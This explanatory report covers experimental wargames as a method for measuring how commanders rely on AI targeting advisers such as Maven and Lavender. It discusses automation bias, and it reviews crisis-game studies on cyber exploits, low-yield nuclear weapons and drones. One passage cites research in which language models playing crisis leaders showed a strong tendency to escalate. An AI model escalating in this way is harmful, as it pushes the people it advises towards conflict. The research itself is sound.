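# Measuring how decision-makers respond to AI recommendations with experimental wargames

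## What is an experimental wargame, and why use one to study AI advice?

An experimental wargame is a simulated crisis that researchers run many times with human players, randomly varying one feature between games to measure how it affects the players' decisions. Political scientists have used the method mostly to study how conflicts escalate. It also suits the newer question of how people respond to AI advisers, which armed forces now use. These systems give an assessment or a recommendation to a person who then decides (military writers call them decision-support systems). The outcome therefore depends both on the system's accuracy and on whether commanders use good advice and catch bad advice.

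### AI advisers already in use

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, software that the US military uses for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, the software puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on a single map, where computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user can pick a target, look through a ranked list of the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. Human analysts are still responsible for checking the labels.

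CSIS credits the system with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Commanders value this speed, but critics worry that it leaves people less time to check the targets. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

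Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, is a more disputed case. According to allegations summarised by Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many of a set of characteristics they matched, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Israeli intelligence reportedly knew that the system was about 90 per cent accurate, which would mean some 3,700 wrong names on a list of that size. Yet officers admitted to spending about 20 seconds before approving a strike, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*. By Fortune's summary, they mostly used that time to confirm that the target was a man.

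The Israeli military replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of the targets, according to The Conversation. The officers are unnamed, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, calls the testimony largely unverified. Relying on later reporting, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, judge the story of approval within seconds likely incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

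Outsiders cannot verify how quickly officers approved targets, and even exact timings would not show whether the AI caused the haste. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the reported haste to a likely mix of excess trust in the machine, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. Tired officers under the same pressure might rush through a human analyst's list just as quickly.

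### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means following an automated system more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. It produces two types of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a radar operator disregards a fast-approaching aircraft because no warning has appeared on the screen. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when an operator fires at an airliner because the system labelled it hostile. Better systems can make such errors more likely. In research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made significantly more of them when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, perhaps because they had lost the habit of checking.

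Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than human judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. So an override, a decision that goes against the adviser's recommendation, is not in itself a sign of healthy human control.

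Most legal and ethical writing on military AI focuses on the risk that people will defer to it too readily. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that scholars often assert this automation bias without evidence and overlook research in which people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. Shereshevsky and two colleagues ran an experiment in which people approved strikes more readily when the advice came from a human intelligence officer than from an AI adviser, and they found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky warns against relying heavily on a single study, but the result challenges the assumption that people will simply approve whatever an AI recommends.

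### Why real crises cannot supply the data

Real crises could provide better evidence, but few are on record. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) mentions a standard dataset that covers 482 international crises between 1918 and 2016, or about five a year worldwide. The dataset ends the year before Project Maven began.

Individual strikes are far more common than crises, with 13,000 targets in 38 days, but researchers can't use them as a sample because they can't see what the system recommended each time and what the officer then did. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes it as unclear exactly how, and how far, US forces were using it.

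Even if the files were opened, they would still lack a comparison. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike in the Syrian village of Barisha, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. Nobody can tell from this case whether the commander would have done the same if a human analyst had spotted the vehicle, because the strike happened only once, with the software.

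Larger numbers do not solve this problem. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the US military introduced AI into its targeting, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. That counts against the promise that AI would make strikes less harmful to civilians, but a rise in harm can also come from more strikes, looser rules or a different enemy, all of which may change in the same months as the software.

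### What counts as a wargame

If the comparison does not exist in the world, researchers have to create it, and a wargame is one way to do so. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) defines a wargame by four features. It has human players, a scenario that immerses them in a situation (usually through a backstory, a role and briefing papers), rules that limit what they may do, and consequences inside the game for their choices. For example, a team that fires a missile in one move must deal with the reply in the next. The definition does not require a war, as Tecott (2022) points out in *Article Review 157*; researchers can also build games about natural disasters or business competition.

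The four features distinguish wargames from similar methods. A military field exercise uses actual forces, whereas a wargame moves them only on a map or a screen. A computer simulation may share a wargame's scenario and rules, but software makes the decisions, following instructions that a modeller wrote beforehand. A simulation therefore can't measure how people respond to AI advice. To simulate a commander who accepts a system's recommendation four times out of five, the modeller must first supply that rate, which nobody knows. Crisis games in which language models play the leaders have the same limit. Rautenbach cites research in which such models showed a strong tendency to escalate, which bears on what an AI adviser might recommend but not on what a person would do with the recommendation.

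The survey experiment is the method most similar to an experimental wargame. Respondents read a short scenario in which the researcher randomly varies some detail, and everyone answers the same questions. It is cheap and can include hundreds of human participants. Kahn and colleagues ran one with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took a median of 12 minutes. Its weakness is that respondents experience so little. Letchford and colleagues list the usual doubts about whether respondents take in the detail that was varied, think through the complications, or feel immersed at all. Respondents also typically answer alone, while real crisis decisions tend to come out of argument among several people. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues expect wargames to have more ecological validity, meaning that behaviour in the test is closer to behaviour in the real setting, but Tecott notes that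 this still needs to be tested.

### One game or many

Most wargames are not experiments. Proud Prophet, the best-known American nuclear wargame of the Cold War, shows the uses and limits of a single game.

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the idea to Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger in 1981, and the Pentagon played the game in the summer of 1983 with several hundred participants. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, published in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, reconstructs the game. A blue team followed NATO doctrine, and a red team drawn from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and elsewhere followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs secretly made the final decisions through stand-ins, and Schelling led the umpires. The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn. When the NATO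 line began to break, Weinberger ordered limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery. The red team responded with similar strikes, both sides escalated to larger weapons, and the game ended in general nuclear war with half a billion dead.

Weinberger and the chairman afterwards dropped several strategic concepts, including the early use of nuclear weapons. The game plainly made powerful people think, but it is weak evidence about cause and effect. Most accounts attribute the escalation to NATO's doctrine, and they may be right, but the opening scenario, the umpires' rulings, or the temperament of the few people making the decisions could also have caused it. Americans played the "Soviets" who refused to stop after a limited strike. A second run might also have ended differently. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) warns that the same game with the same players can produce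 another result on another day, for reasons that are hard to trace.

An experimental wargame deals with this by being played repeatedly under controlled conditions. Letchford and colleagues, most of them at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley, define it as a wargame that uses rigorous experimental techniques to test a hypothesis. Their own game, SIGNAL, has been played hundreds of times. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) developed their version of the method in *Wargaming as a Methodology* around another such game, the International Crisis Wargame. Both games rely on the same logic, which a small invented example can illustrate.

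### Treatment, control and random assignment

Forty teams each command a warship in a tense strait. Every team gets the same briefing, the same radar track of an unidentified aircraft and the same few minutes to decide whether to fire. The organisers randomly assign twenty teams to the treatment version, in which an AI adviser labels the aircraft hostile and recommends firing. The other twenty play the control version, which is identical except that it has no adviser.

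Suppose 14 of the 20 treatment teams fire, and 8 of the 20 control teams. In the treatment games, 70 per cent of teams agreed with the AI, and this is the only kind of figure that real strike records contain. But 40 per cent of teams fired without an AI, so many of those that agreed would probably have fired anyway. The estimated effect of the advice is the difference, 30 percentage points. This effect is called reliance, the change in a decision that the advice causes, as distinct from agreement with the advice.

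Drawing lots matters as much as the subtraction. If the teams had chosen whether to switch the adviser on, the confident ones might have left it off, and the 30 points would combine the effects of advice and confidence. Random assignment balances confidence and every other trait across the two versions on average, including traits nobody measured.

It does not rule out chance. If these forty decisions were shuffled at random into two groups of twenty, a gap of 30 percentage points or more, in either direction, would still appear about 11 per cent of the time. Forty teams are therefore too few to be sure of even a large effect, and a single game, however elaborate, can't reveal one at all.

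The choice of control also determines what the experiment measures. If the control teams have no adviser, the 30-point difference is the effect of getting advice at all. To learn whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine, the designers need to give the control teams the same recommendation from a human staff officer, the comparison Kahn and colleagues used with their cadets. The designers also know what the aircraft is. If they made it an airliner, the extra teams that fired committed errors of commission. If they run the game again with a real attacker, and teams with the adviser hold fire at least as often as the others, those teams have failed to use good advice.

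Researchers disagree about how far such a result can be used for prediction. In PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), Schneider says that wargames explain why an outcome came about but do not predict what will happen. Tecott finds this too modest, arguing that if a well-designed game, repeated many times, shows that some factor changes behaviour, scholars have reason to raise their estimate of its effect outside the game. Tecott's view seems more useful for studying AI advice, provided it is used to predict the difference an AI adviser makes, not how a particular crisis will end.

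Tecott also warns that wargames take a great deal of money and labour, and argues that scholars should not use them where real-world data is readily available. Repetition also limits the design, because a game that hundreds of groups can play in the same way has to be fairly simple. The designers of SIGNAL gave up battlefield realism and the professional policymakers who play seminar games in order to get a large sample.

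## How is an experimental wargame built and run?

Wargame designers have to choose the research question, the number of repetitions, the players, the rules, the scenario and the records they will keep. Most of these choices involve trade-offs. According to Tecott's summary, Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise researchers to settle the trade-offs based on their research question, and offer no formula for doing so.

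The International Crisis Wargame is a good worked example because its designers published both their reasoning and their results. Schechter and colleagues (2021) explained the design, and *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reported what 580 players in 115 teams did in the game.

### From a question to four conditions

Nuclear-armed states control their weapons through a network of warning systems, communication links and command posts. The designers wanted to know whether leaders would become more likely to use nuclear weapons if one side could hack into the other's network. They couldn't learn this from public records because states keep such operations secret.

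Scholars had proposed three answers. Leaders who fear losing control of their weapons might fire them while they still can. Uncertainty about that control might instead make them cautious. Or the hacker, believing the enemy's weapons can be switched off, might become bold enough to attack them.

The designers tested these ideas with two treatments: an exploit, which let a team hack its rival's nuclear command, and a vulnerability, which let the rival hack the team's own. The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: exploit only, vulnerability only, both or neither. If fear drives nuclear use, teams with only a vulnerability should be the quickest to fire, whereas if overconfidence drives it, teams with an exploit should be.

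The designers made both treatments extreme. The exploit had a high probability of success and would stop the rival from launching. Such an exploit would be unlikely in reality unless the rival had a very centralised network with few backups. Earlier research had rarely found that cyber operations change behaviour, and the designers reasoned that if even an extreme capability had no effect, they could rule out a large role for weaker ones. However, any effect found this way may be larger than a realistic exploit would produce.

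Every team received two extra pages of intelligence, one about an exploit and one about a vulnerability, even if a page only reported that the team had none. Schechter and colleagues placed these pages among the other briefing papers as a compromise. They needed players to notice the information, because missing it would spoil the data, but singling it out might let players guess what the experiment was about.

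### Repetitions and players

To make the International Crisis Wargame easy to repeat, its designers have a facilitator read from a script, hand out papers at set times and add no other information. The two scenarios together take about three hours. The designers ran the game twelve times at eleven venues, including the US Naval War College, Stanford, an online platform, and sites in Norway, Argentina and Thailand.

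Some professional wargamers doubt that repetition can achieve much. NATO's wargaming handbook lists as a limitation that "wargames are not reproducible", since no two groups of people decide alike, and it advises against using a wargame alone for quantitative analysis. The events of any one game can't be reproduced, but an experiment only needs its games to start the same way. The handbook also accepts that wargames could yield meaningful numbers given considerable time and resources, so the disagreement is partly about the time and resources required.

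A wargame produces far fewer data points when players decide in groups. Each team of four to six people submitted a single plan, so 580 players produced at most 115 decisions in each scenario, or about 29 per condition. The designers accepted this because they wanted the group discussion that surveys usually leave out. They assigned players to teams at random and let each team divide up roles such as head of state, defence minister and intelligence adviser. The roles carried no special powers or information, but they helped players organise themselves and get into the story.

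NATO's handbook requires qualified players, at least for games meant to produce analysis. The International Crisis Wargame included both experienced professionals and students. Of its players, 56 per cent had fifteen or more years of professional experience, 16 per cent had nuclear expertise and 15 per cent had cyber expertise. About 71 per cent were American and 73 per cent were men. Mixing players with different backgrounds makes the results less likely to reflect the habits of one profession, but it also adds variation unrelated to the treatment, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

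### Moves and sides

The rules set what players may do, how many moves they get and how time passes. The Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* distinguishes games that jump from one move to the next, perhaps skipping a month of routine troop movements, from games with a running clock, in which half an hour of play might represent a day. A running clock gives researchers a continuous stream of decisions, but teams work at different speeds, so the organisers may have to pause the game to let the slower ones catch up.

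Each team in the International Crisis Wargame makes one move in each of two scenarios, and the first move does not affect the second. Schneider's archive record of the game, *International Crisis Stability War Game*, therefore lists "2 separate moves", while the 2023 paper calls it a one-move game.

A wargame's sides are its groups of players with opposing interests. In a two-sided game, each team faces a live opponent who is trying to win. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-sided game called Island Intercept, where players represent the United States and China in a crisis that begins around Taiwan. Players choose from cards that each describe a cyber capability, its costs and its chance of success, and an umpire uses dice to decide the results.

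Live opponents bring in bluff, surprise and retaliation, which all matter in a real crisis, but they also make games hard to compare. By the third move, one team may face an invasion while another has received a peace offer. If those teams then decide differently, either the opponent or the treatment could be the cause. Two teams that play each other also affect each other's decisions, so researchers can't count them as two independent results.

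In a one-sided game, the players face a situation but no opposing team. The Naval War College handbook gives the example of a game about how fast forces use up their supplies. In a "1.5-sided" game, which falls between one-sided and two-sided, the organisers play the opponent from a script. They may have prepared replies to the most likely actions, but they do not try to outwit the players. Every team faces the same behaviour, so researchers can still compare teams, and the players keep some sense of facing an enemy. However, the script's writers have to guess how a rival would behave, and Tecott counts the difficulty of representing an adversary's thinking among the main obstacles to applying wargame results to the real world. A team that does something unforeseen may also get a reply that makes no sense.

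Schneider and colleagues call their game one-sided. The rival country escalates between the first scenario and the second, but it does so in the same way whatever the team has done, and Reddie and colleagues describe its behaviour as pre-scripted. In a 1.5-sided version, the organisers would choose among prepared replies.

The designers worried that players with only one move would make dramatic gestures that they would avoid in a longer crisis. They were reassured because many plans contained conditional steps (if the rival does this, we will do that), and many players who held back their exploit in the first scenario said they were saving it for later.

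### Adjudication

After the players move, someone usually has to adjudicate, or decide what happens as a result. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules determine the outcome, as in chess. In free adjudication, an umpire relies on professional judgement, which the Naval War College handbook compares to judging an art show. Semirigid adjudication combines the two.

An umpire who is free to decide outcomes can respond to ideas that the game's designers did not foresee. But Tecott warns that umpires often work in a hurry and out of sight, have research or teaching goals of their own, and sometimes steer a game in the direction they want. Letchford and colleagues add that researchers can't repeat a game precisely if it relies on umpires. If umpires were harsher in the treatment games than in the control games, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the rulings from the effect of the treatment.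 Fixed rules avoid this problem but limit players to actions that the rules cover.

The International Crisis Wargame has no adjudication. Each team hands in a plan and never learns what it would have led to. This lets the researchers compare all the plans directly, but it also makes the game a borderline case of a wargame. The definition by Lin-Greenberg, Schneider and colleagues requires consequences inside the game, and NATO's likewise has people make decisions and "respond to the consequences of those decisions". By either definition, the International Crisis Wargame is closer to a long survey experiment that people complete in groups.

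The wargame seems to hold attention better than an ordinary survey. When its designers compared an online run with a survey that used the same material, 97.5 per cent of the players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73 per cent of the survey respondents. This shows that the players took in what they read, but not that they decided as they would in a real crisis.

### The scenario

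The players form the cabinet of a country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, has equal military and economic strength and also has nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, then declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades Our State, readies its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

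The designers invented the countries for two reasons. Many players worked or had worked in government, and an invented crisis meant they did not have to worry about revealing secrets. The designers also wanted to know how people behave in many kinds of crisis, and a scenario about Russia, for example, would encourage players to act on their views of Russia. This worked only partly, since 59 per cent of players said they had thought of a particular country. However, the countries they named ranged from India and Pakistan to Venezuela, so no single real conflict shaped the results. Reddie and colleagues found that players of their own game, SIGNAL, made a stronger association with a real country. They treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia, although nothing identified it as Russia.

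Small details can matter more than designers expect. The briefing booklets mentioned a port in Gray Region, and many teams made it central to their aims even though the facilitator never brought it up. American players in particular struggled to see why a country would fight over the region unless it held something valuable. Every condition had the same port, so it could not create a false difference between them, but it may have made all the teams more eager to fight.

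### The data

Before the first game, researchers need to decide what to record, because they can't go back and ask a team what it was thinking. The main record in the International Crisis Wargame is a written response plan. Each team describes its strategy in its own words, ticks the actions it will take from a list of sixteen, states the outcome it wants and ranks its objectives. The list makes plans easy to count and compare, but it may also suggest actions that players wouldn't have considered. Reddie and colleagues ask whether people who choose from a list behave like people who can propose anything.

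After each scenario, the players fill in surveys individually, which can reveal disagreement that doesn't show in the joint plan. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. Facilitators also took notes at some sessions, but Schechter and colleagues give the notes little weight because the facilitators had no standard way of recording behaviour. They also caution against treating survey answers as decisions, since a majority of individuals may favour one course while the team, after arguing, picks another.

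### What the teams did

In the first scenario, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations. A third put their nuclear forces on alert, and none used nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, 81 per cent put their nuclear forces on alert and 9 per cent used nuclear weapons. All the teams played the scenarios in the same order, so some of this increase could be because they had already spent an hour or more in the crisis. The order does not bias the comparison between conditions.

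| Condition | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Nuclear use, scenario 1 | Nuclear use, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 0% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 0% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither (control) | 28% | 0% | 0% |

In the second scenario, almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit went on alert, and the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

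These results count against the theory that fear leads to early nuclear use. If the four conditions were about equal in size, roughly six teams with only an exploit and three teams with both features used nuclear weapons, and no other teams did. By chance alone, all nine would be teams with an exploit less than 1% of the time. The difference between six and three could easily be due to chance, as could the difference in alerts in the first scenario.

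The response plans suggest how the exploit had this effect. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign, meaning an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons. Of these, 20 planned to use the cyber exploit, another 19 planned to combine it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four planned to attack without it. Many players also regarded hacking as less escalatory than a visible strike, even though the hack was meant to disable the other side's nuclear deterrent.

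Schneider and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. But the briefing told teams that the exploit would probably work, so believing it was not unreasonable. The teams' treatment of the vulnerability is better evidence of overconfidence. The two pages used nearly identical wording about the chance of success and the uncertainties, yet players tended to trust their own exploit and play down the enemy's. Many teams planned to patch the weakness, although the briefing said it was unclear how to do so. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. The game had no adjudicator who could tell them that the attack had failed.

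By inventing those exploits, some of the comparison teams acted as though they had received the treatment, which probably reduces the measured effect of the exploit. An experiment on AI advisers could have a similar problem if comparison teams consulted an AI system of their own.

The evidence for the second theory, that vulnerability makes leaders cautious, is weaker than the evidence against the first. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said that it had led to nuclear restraint. Some doubted that their weapons would work. But control teams did not use nuclear weapons either, so there was no nuclear use for the vulnerability to prevent. The vulnerability also made no difference to alerts in the first scenario. The players' explanations may be sincere, but the only behaviour that supports them is the lower rate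 of alert in the second scenario.

### Delegated and automated launch

Some teams with a vulnerability made their weapons less dependent on the link to leaders, in case hackers cut it. They either delegated launch authority in advance to lower-ranking commanders or automated the launch. This response worried the researchers more than the teams' restraint reassured them.

One team had both an exploit and a vulnerability. It authorised local commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell Other State it had done so. Another planned to emphasise "dead hand" orders, under which retaliation goes ahead even if the leadership can no longer order it. A third wrote about bringing its command system to an "autonomous level".

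Announcing these plans might deter an enemy from cutting off the leaders, because the enemy would gain little if the weapons will fire without them. But the plans also mean that a junior commander's misjudgement or a false alarm could start a nuclear war, with no leader able to stop it. Under the first team's orders, hacking alone would have been enough to trigger a nuclear strike.

Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" turned to delegation or automation. Their evidence is mostly the wording of individual plans, so it shows that experienced people will propose such steps under pressure, but not how much a vulnerability increases the likelihood that they will. It also doesn't measure reliance on an AI adviser, because these teams gave up the decision itself in advance. The two behaviors may be related, since both require people under threat to judge how far to trust a machine.

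### Why "quasi-experimental"?

Schneider and colleagues call the design quasi-experimental without explaining the term. It usually describes a study without random assignment, but the organisers of the International Crisis Wargame did assign teams at random. They probably use the term as in their earlier article, where Schechter and colleagues argue that games can be more or less experimental, depending on how much the designers control. The treatment, script and papers stayed fixed, while the players and settings varied a good deal over more than two years. Naval officers played in Norway and Argentina, Indian and Pakistani experts played in Thailand (where they completed only the first scenario), and graduate students played at MIT and Tufts. Some teams had separate rooms and others shared one, though the researchers saw no difference in the outcomes.

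Random assignment should prevent this variety from favouring one condition over another. Recruitment raises a separate problem. The organisers advertised a general "international crisis" game to avoid steering people towards cyber operations, but some advertisements mentioned new technologies, including cyber. People who joined for that reason may have been keener than others to use the exploit. That would raise more doubt about whether the result applies to other people than about whether the exploit caused the difference among these players.

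The researchers acknowledge several other limits. The two countries were equally strong, and at least 40 per cent of the players thought an unequal contest would have increased their cyber activity. The researchers had not expected players to trust the exploit so much more than they feared the vulnerability, and they want later games to vary how the exploit is described. They have not yet examined in detail how experts and non-experts differed. They also chose the number of moves and sides and the level of abstraction with little research to show which choices make a wargame better.

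### The three-way trade-off

Reddie and colleagues argue that such choices pull designers towards three goals that they can't fully achieve together: analytical utility (how clearly the game answers the research question), contextual realism (how faithful it is to the real world), and player engagement. They call this the wargamer's trilemma.

The goals of realism, engagement and analysis conflict with one another. Realistic detail can hide the effect that researchers are looking for, because players may react to the detail instead of the treatment. It can also bore them. A player acting as a national leader would soon lose interest if they had to choose rations and uniforms for thousands of troops. Players enjoy having many options, but the more options they have, the more games researchers need to run to distinguish a pattern from chance.

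In their view, the International Crisis Wargame maximises analytical utility. Its invented countries make it less realistic, although the detailed briefings restore some realism, and players may lose interest because their actions don't change the story. Schechter and colleagues largely accept this description. They say they preferred control and repetition to complexity and immersion, but report that players were heavily invested in the outcome despite the simple design.

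The trilemma is based on experience, and Reddie and colleagues call it a simplification. They have not measured how much engagement designers lose as they gain control, and players' engagement in the International Crisis Wargame suggests that the loss can be small. Realism and engagement can also support each other, since a believable threat gives players a reason to care. The conflict between realism and analysis is harder to avoid. A live opponent or an umpire with wide discretion makes a crisis more lifelike by letting each game develop differently, so researchers need many more games to tell what effect the treatment had.

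Reddie and colleagues suggest combining methods to offset the weaknesses of each. They recommend checking a tightly controlled game against real-world data, and pairing a more lifelike game with a survey or simulation. Island Intercept's designers, for example, used their two-sided game to develop a survey experiment.

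## What have experimental wargames found about behaviour in crises?

Researchers have mostly used experimental wargames to ask whether new weapons make leaders quicker to escalate. Besides the International Crisis Wargame, the main studies concern low-yield nuclear weapons and drones. Records of Cold War games add evidence about when players hold back. None of these games included an AI adviser, but they show what the method can detect and how much a game's design can affect its results.

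### Low-yield nuclear weapons in SIGNAL

In SIGNAL, three players run the invented countries of Green, Purple and Orange for five rounds on a map of hexagons. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, while Orange has slightly better resources. Players compete to build infrastructure, gain resources and lose as little home territory as possible.

Letchford and colleagues divide each round into three phases. In the signalling phase, players bargain and threaten while placing up to twelve tokens on the map to mark where they might act. They also lay up to eight cards face down. The back of each card shows whether it is for building, conventional attack or nuclear attack, but not the exact action. Players can bluff, but backing a threat by laying a card costs money even if they never use the card. In the action phase, they take turns in random order, each playing a card on a marked hexagon, until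 everyone passes. Income, food and scores are settled in the upkeep phase.

In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used the game to study "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have limited effects such as a small explosion or an electromagnetic pulse. Supporters argue that these weapons strengthen deterrence because a leader could plausibly use them in a regional war. Critics fear that leaders would use them too readily because they promise fewer civilian deaths. They also fear that an enemy could not tell whether an incoming missile carried a small warhead or a large one.

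In the 209 control games, Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroys six hexagons. In the 216 treatment games, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon and a pulse weapon that temporarily disables infrastructure. Reddie and Goldblum estimated the effect with a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.981 + 0.021 × T

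Here p is the probability that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in a game, and T is 1 in treatment games and 0 in control games. Solving for p gives about 73 per cent in both treatment and control games. The tailored weapons raised the odds of nuclear use (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by only 2 per cent. The standard error of 0.218 is much larger than the estimated effect, so the data are compatible with a fall to about 64 per cent of games or a rise to about 81 per cent.

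Players knew that the fifth round was the last, so they could strike then without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the final round, players used nuclear weapons in roughly 61 per cent of control games and 66 per cent of treatment games, a 24 per cent increase in the odds. That difference could also be due to chance.

### Why a survey gave a different answer

The researchers then put a similar question to 208 people in a survey experiment. Respondents advised a national leader through three episodes: a rival planned a military base in a nearby country, an unknown attacker launched a cyber attack, and a nuclear threat followed. About 33 per cent of those with only high-yield weapons recommended nuclear use at some point, against 64 per cent of those who also had tailored weapons. The odds almost quadrupled. (The article's text says that nuclear use became about three times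 as likely, but it misprints the coefficient in its own table.)

Tailored weapons changed what people recommended in the survey but had little visible effect on what players did in the games. Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Nor were the players simply more peaceful, since about 36 per cent of the nuclear-armed players in the control games were the first to use a nuclear weapon, close to the survey's 33 per cent.

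Reddie's explanation, in the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019), is that survey respondents have "no skin in the game". They win or lose nothing by their answers, whereas players have a score to protect. The survey's format may also have contributed. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with tailored weapons seem to have had three nuclear options where the others had one, which would have given them more chances to pick one. When the researchers counted only respondents who ranked a nuclear option first, the figures fell to about 9 per cent without tailored weapons and 15 per cent with them, a difference that chance could explain.

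But the game may also have hidden a real effect, because its tailored weapons were not very useful to players. Pulse weapons made up just under 4 per cent of all nuclear use, and Letchford and colleagues found that players used conventional missiles more often than the similar low-yield weapon. None of the scoring goals rewarded sparing civilians, which is the feature of tailored weapons that critics expect to tempt real leaders. SIGNAL therefore gives little reason to think that tailored weapons are safe, and Reddie and Goldblum see "limited support" for the view that these weapons make nuclear use more likely.

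Both methods did show less use of high-yield weapons when people also had smaller ones. In the survey, the share recommending high-yield weapons fell from about 33 to 20 per cent, which suggests that some respondents used the smaller weapons as a substitute. The fall in the game was too small to rule out chance.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether the lack of a crew could explain this kind of difference in response.

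Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team acted as American military planners and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally, and the wreckage lands in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

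None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes in response, while all three teams with crewed aircraft did. Seven games are very few, but if the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to propose strikes anyway, random assignment would put all three in the crewed condition only one time in 35. The result is still fragile. If one drone team had also proposed strikes, a split at least that strong in the predicted direction would have come up by chance about one time in nine.

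The teams' discussions help explain their choices. Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But these teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing would invite further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, or a show of force.

The teams that had lost a crew spoke more angrily. "The gloves are off," said one Army colonel. Two of these teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, despite the risk of a wider conflict. But teams in both conditions mostly discussed how to deter the next attack, and those that chose strikes looked for targets that would limit casualties.

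The two scenarios also differed in the price of the aircraft, about $4 million for a Predator and about $17 million for an MC-12, and only the crewed version involved deaths. Price probably mattered little, since the teams that lost a crew never mentioned it. To separate the effect of deaths from that of having a person aboard, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US military officers and varied whether the pilot of a crewed aircraft died, was captured or was rescued. In all three cases the officers favoured a harsher response than they did for a drone, so putting a person in danger seems to matter even when no one dies.

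In this case the survey supported the game, which makes the finding more convincing than seven games alone. Both used only American military personnel, though, and elected leaders might pay more attention to public anger. The teams also made only a single decision, with no reply from Katunia.

A milder response to each incident may not make crises safer overall, because incidents may become more common. If leaders expect little retaliation for shooting down a drone, they may do it more often. Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame that supports this concern. States are also more willing to send drones into disputes, as Lin-Greenberg says in the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. The experiment measured only the response to a single loss.

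### Nuclear restraint in the archives

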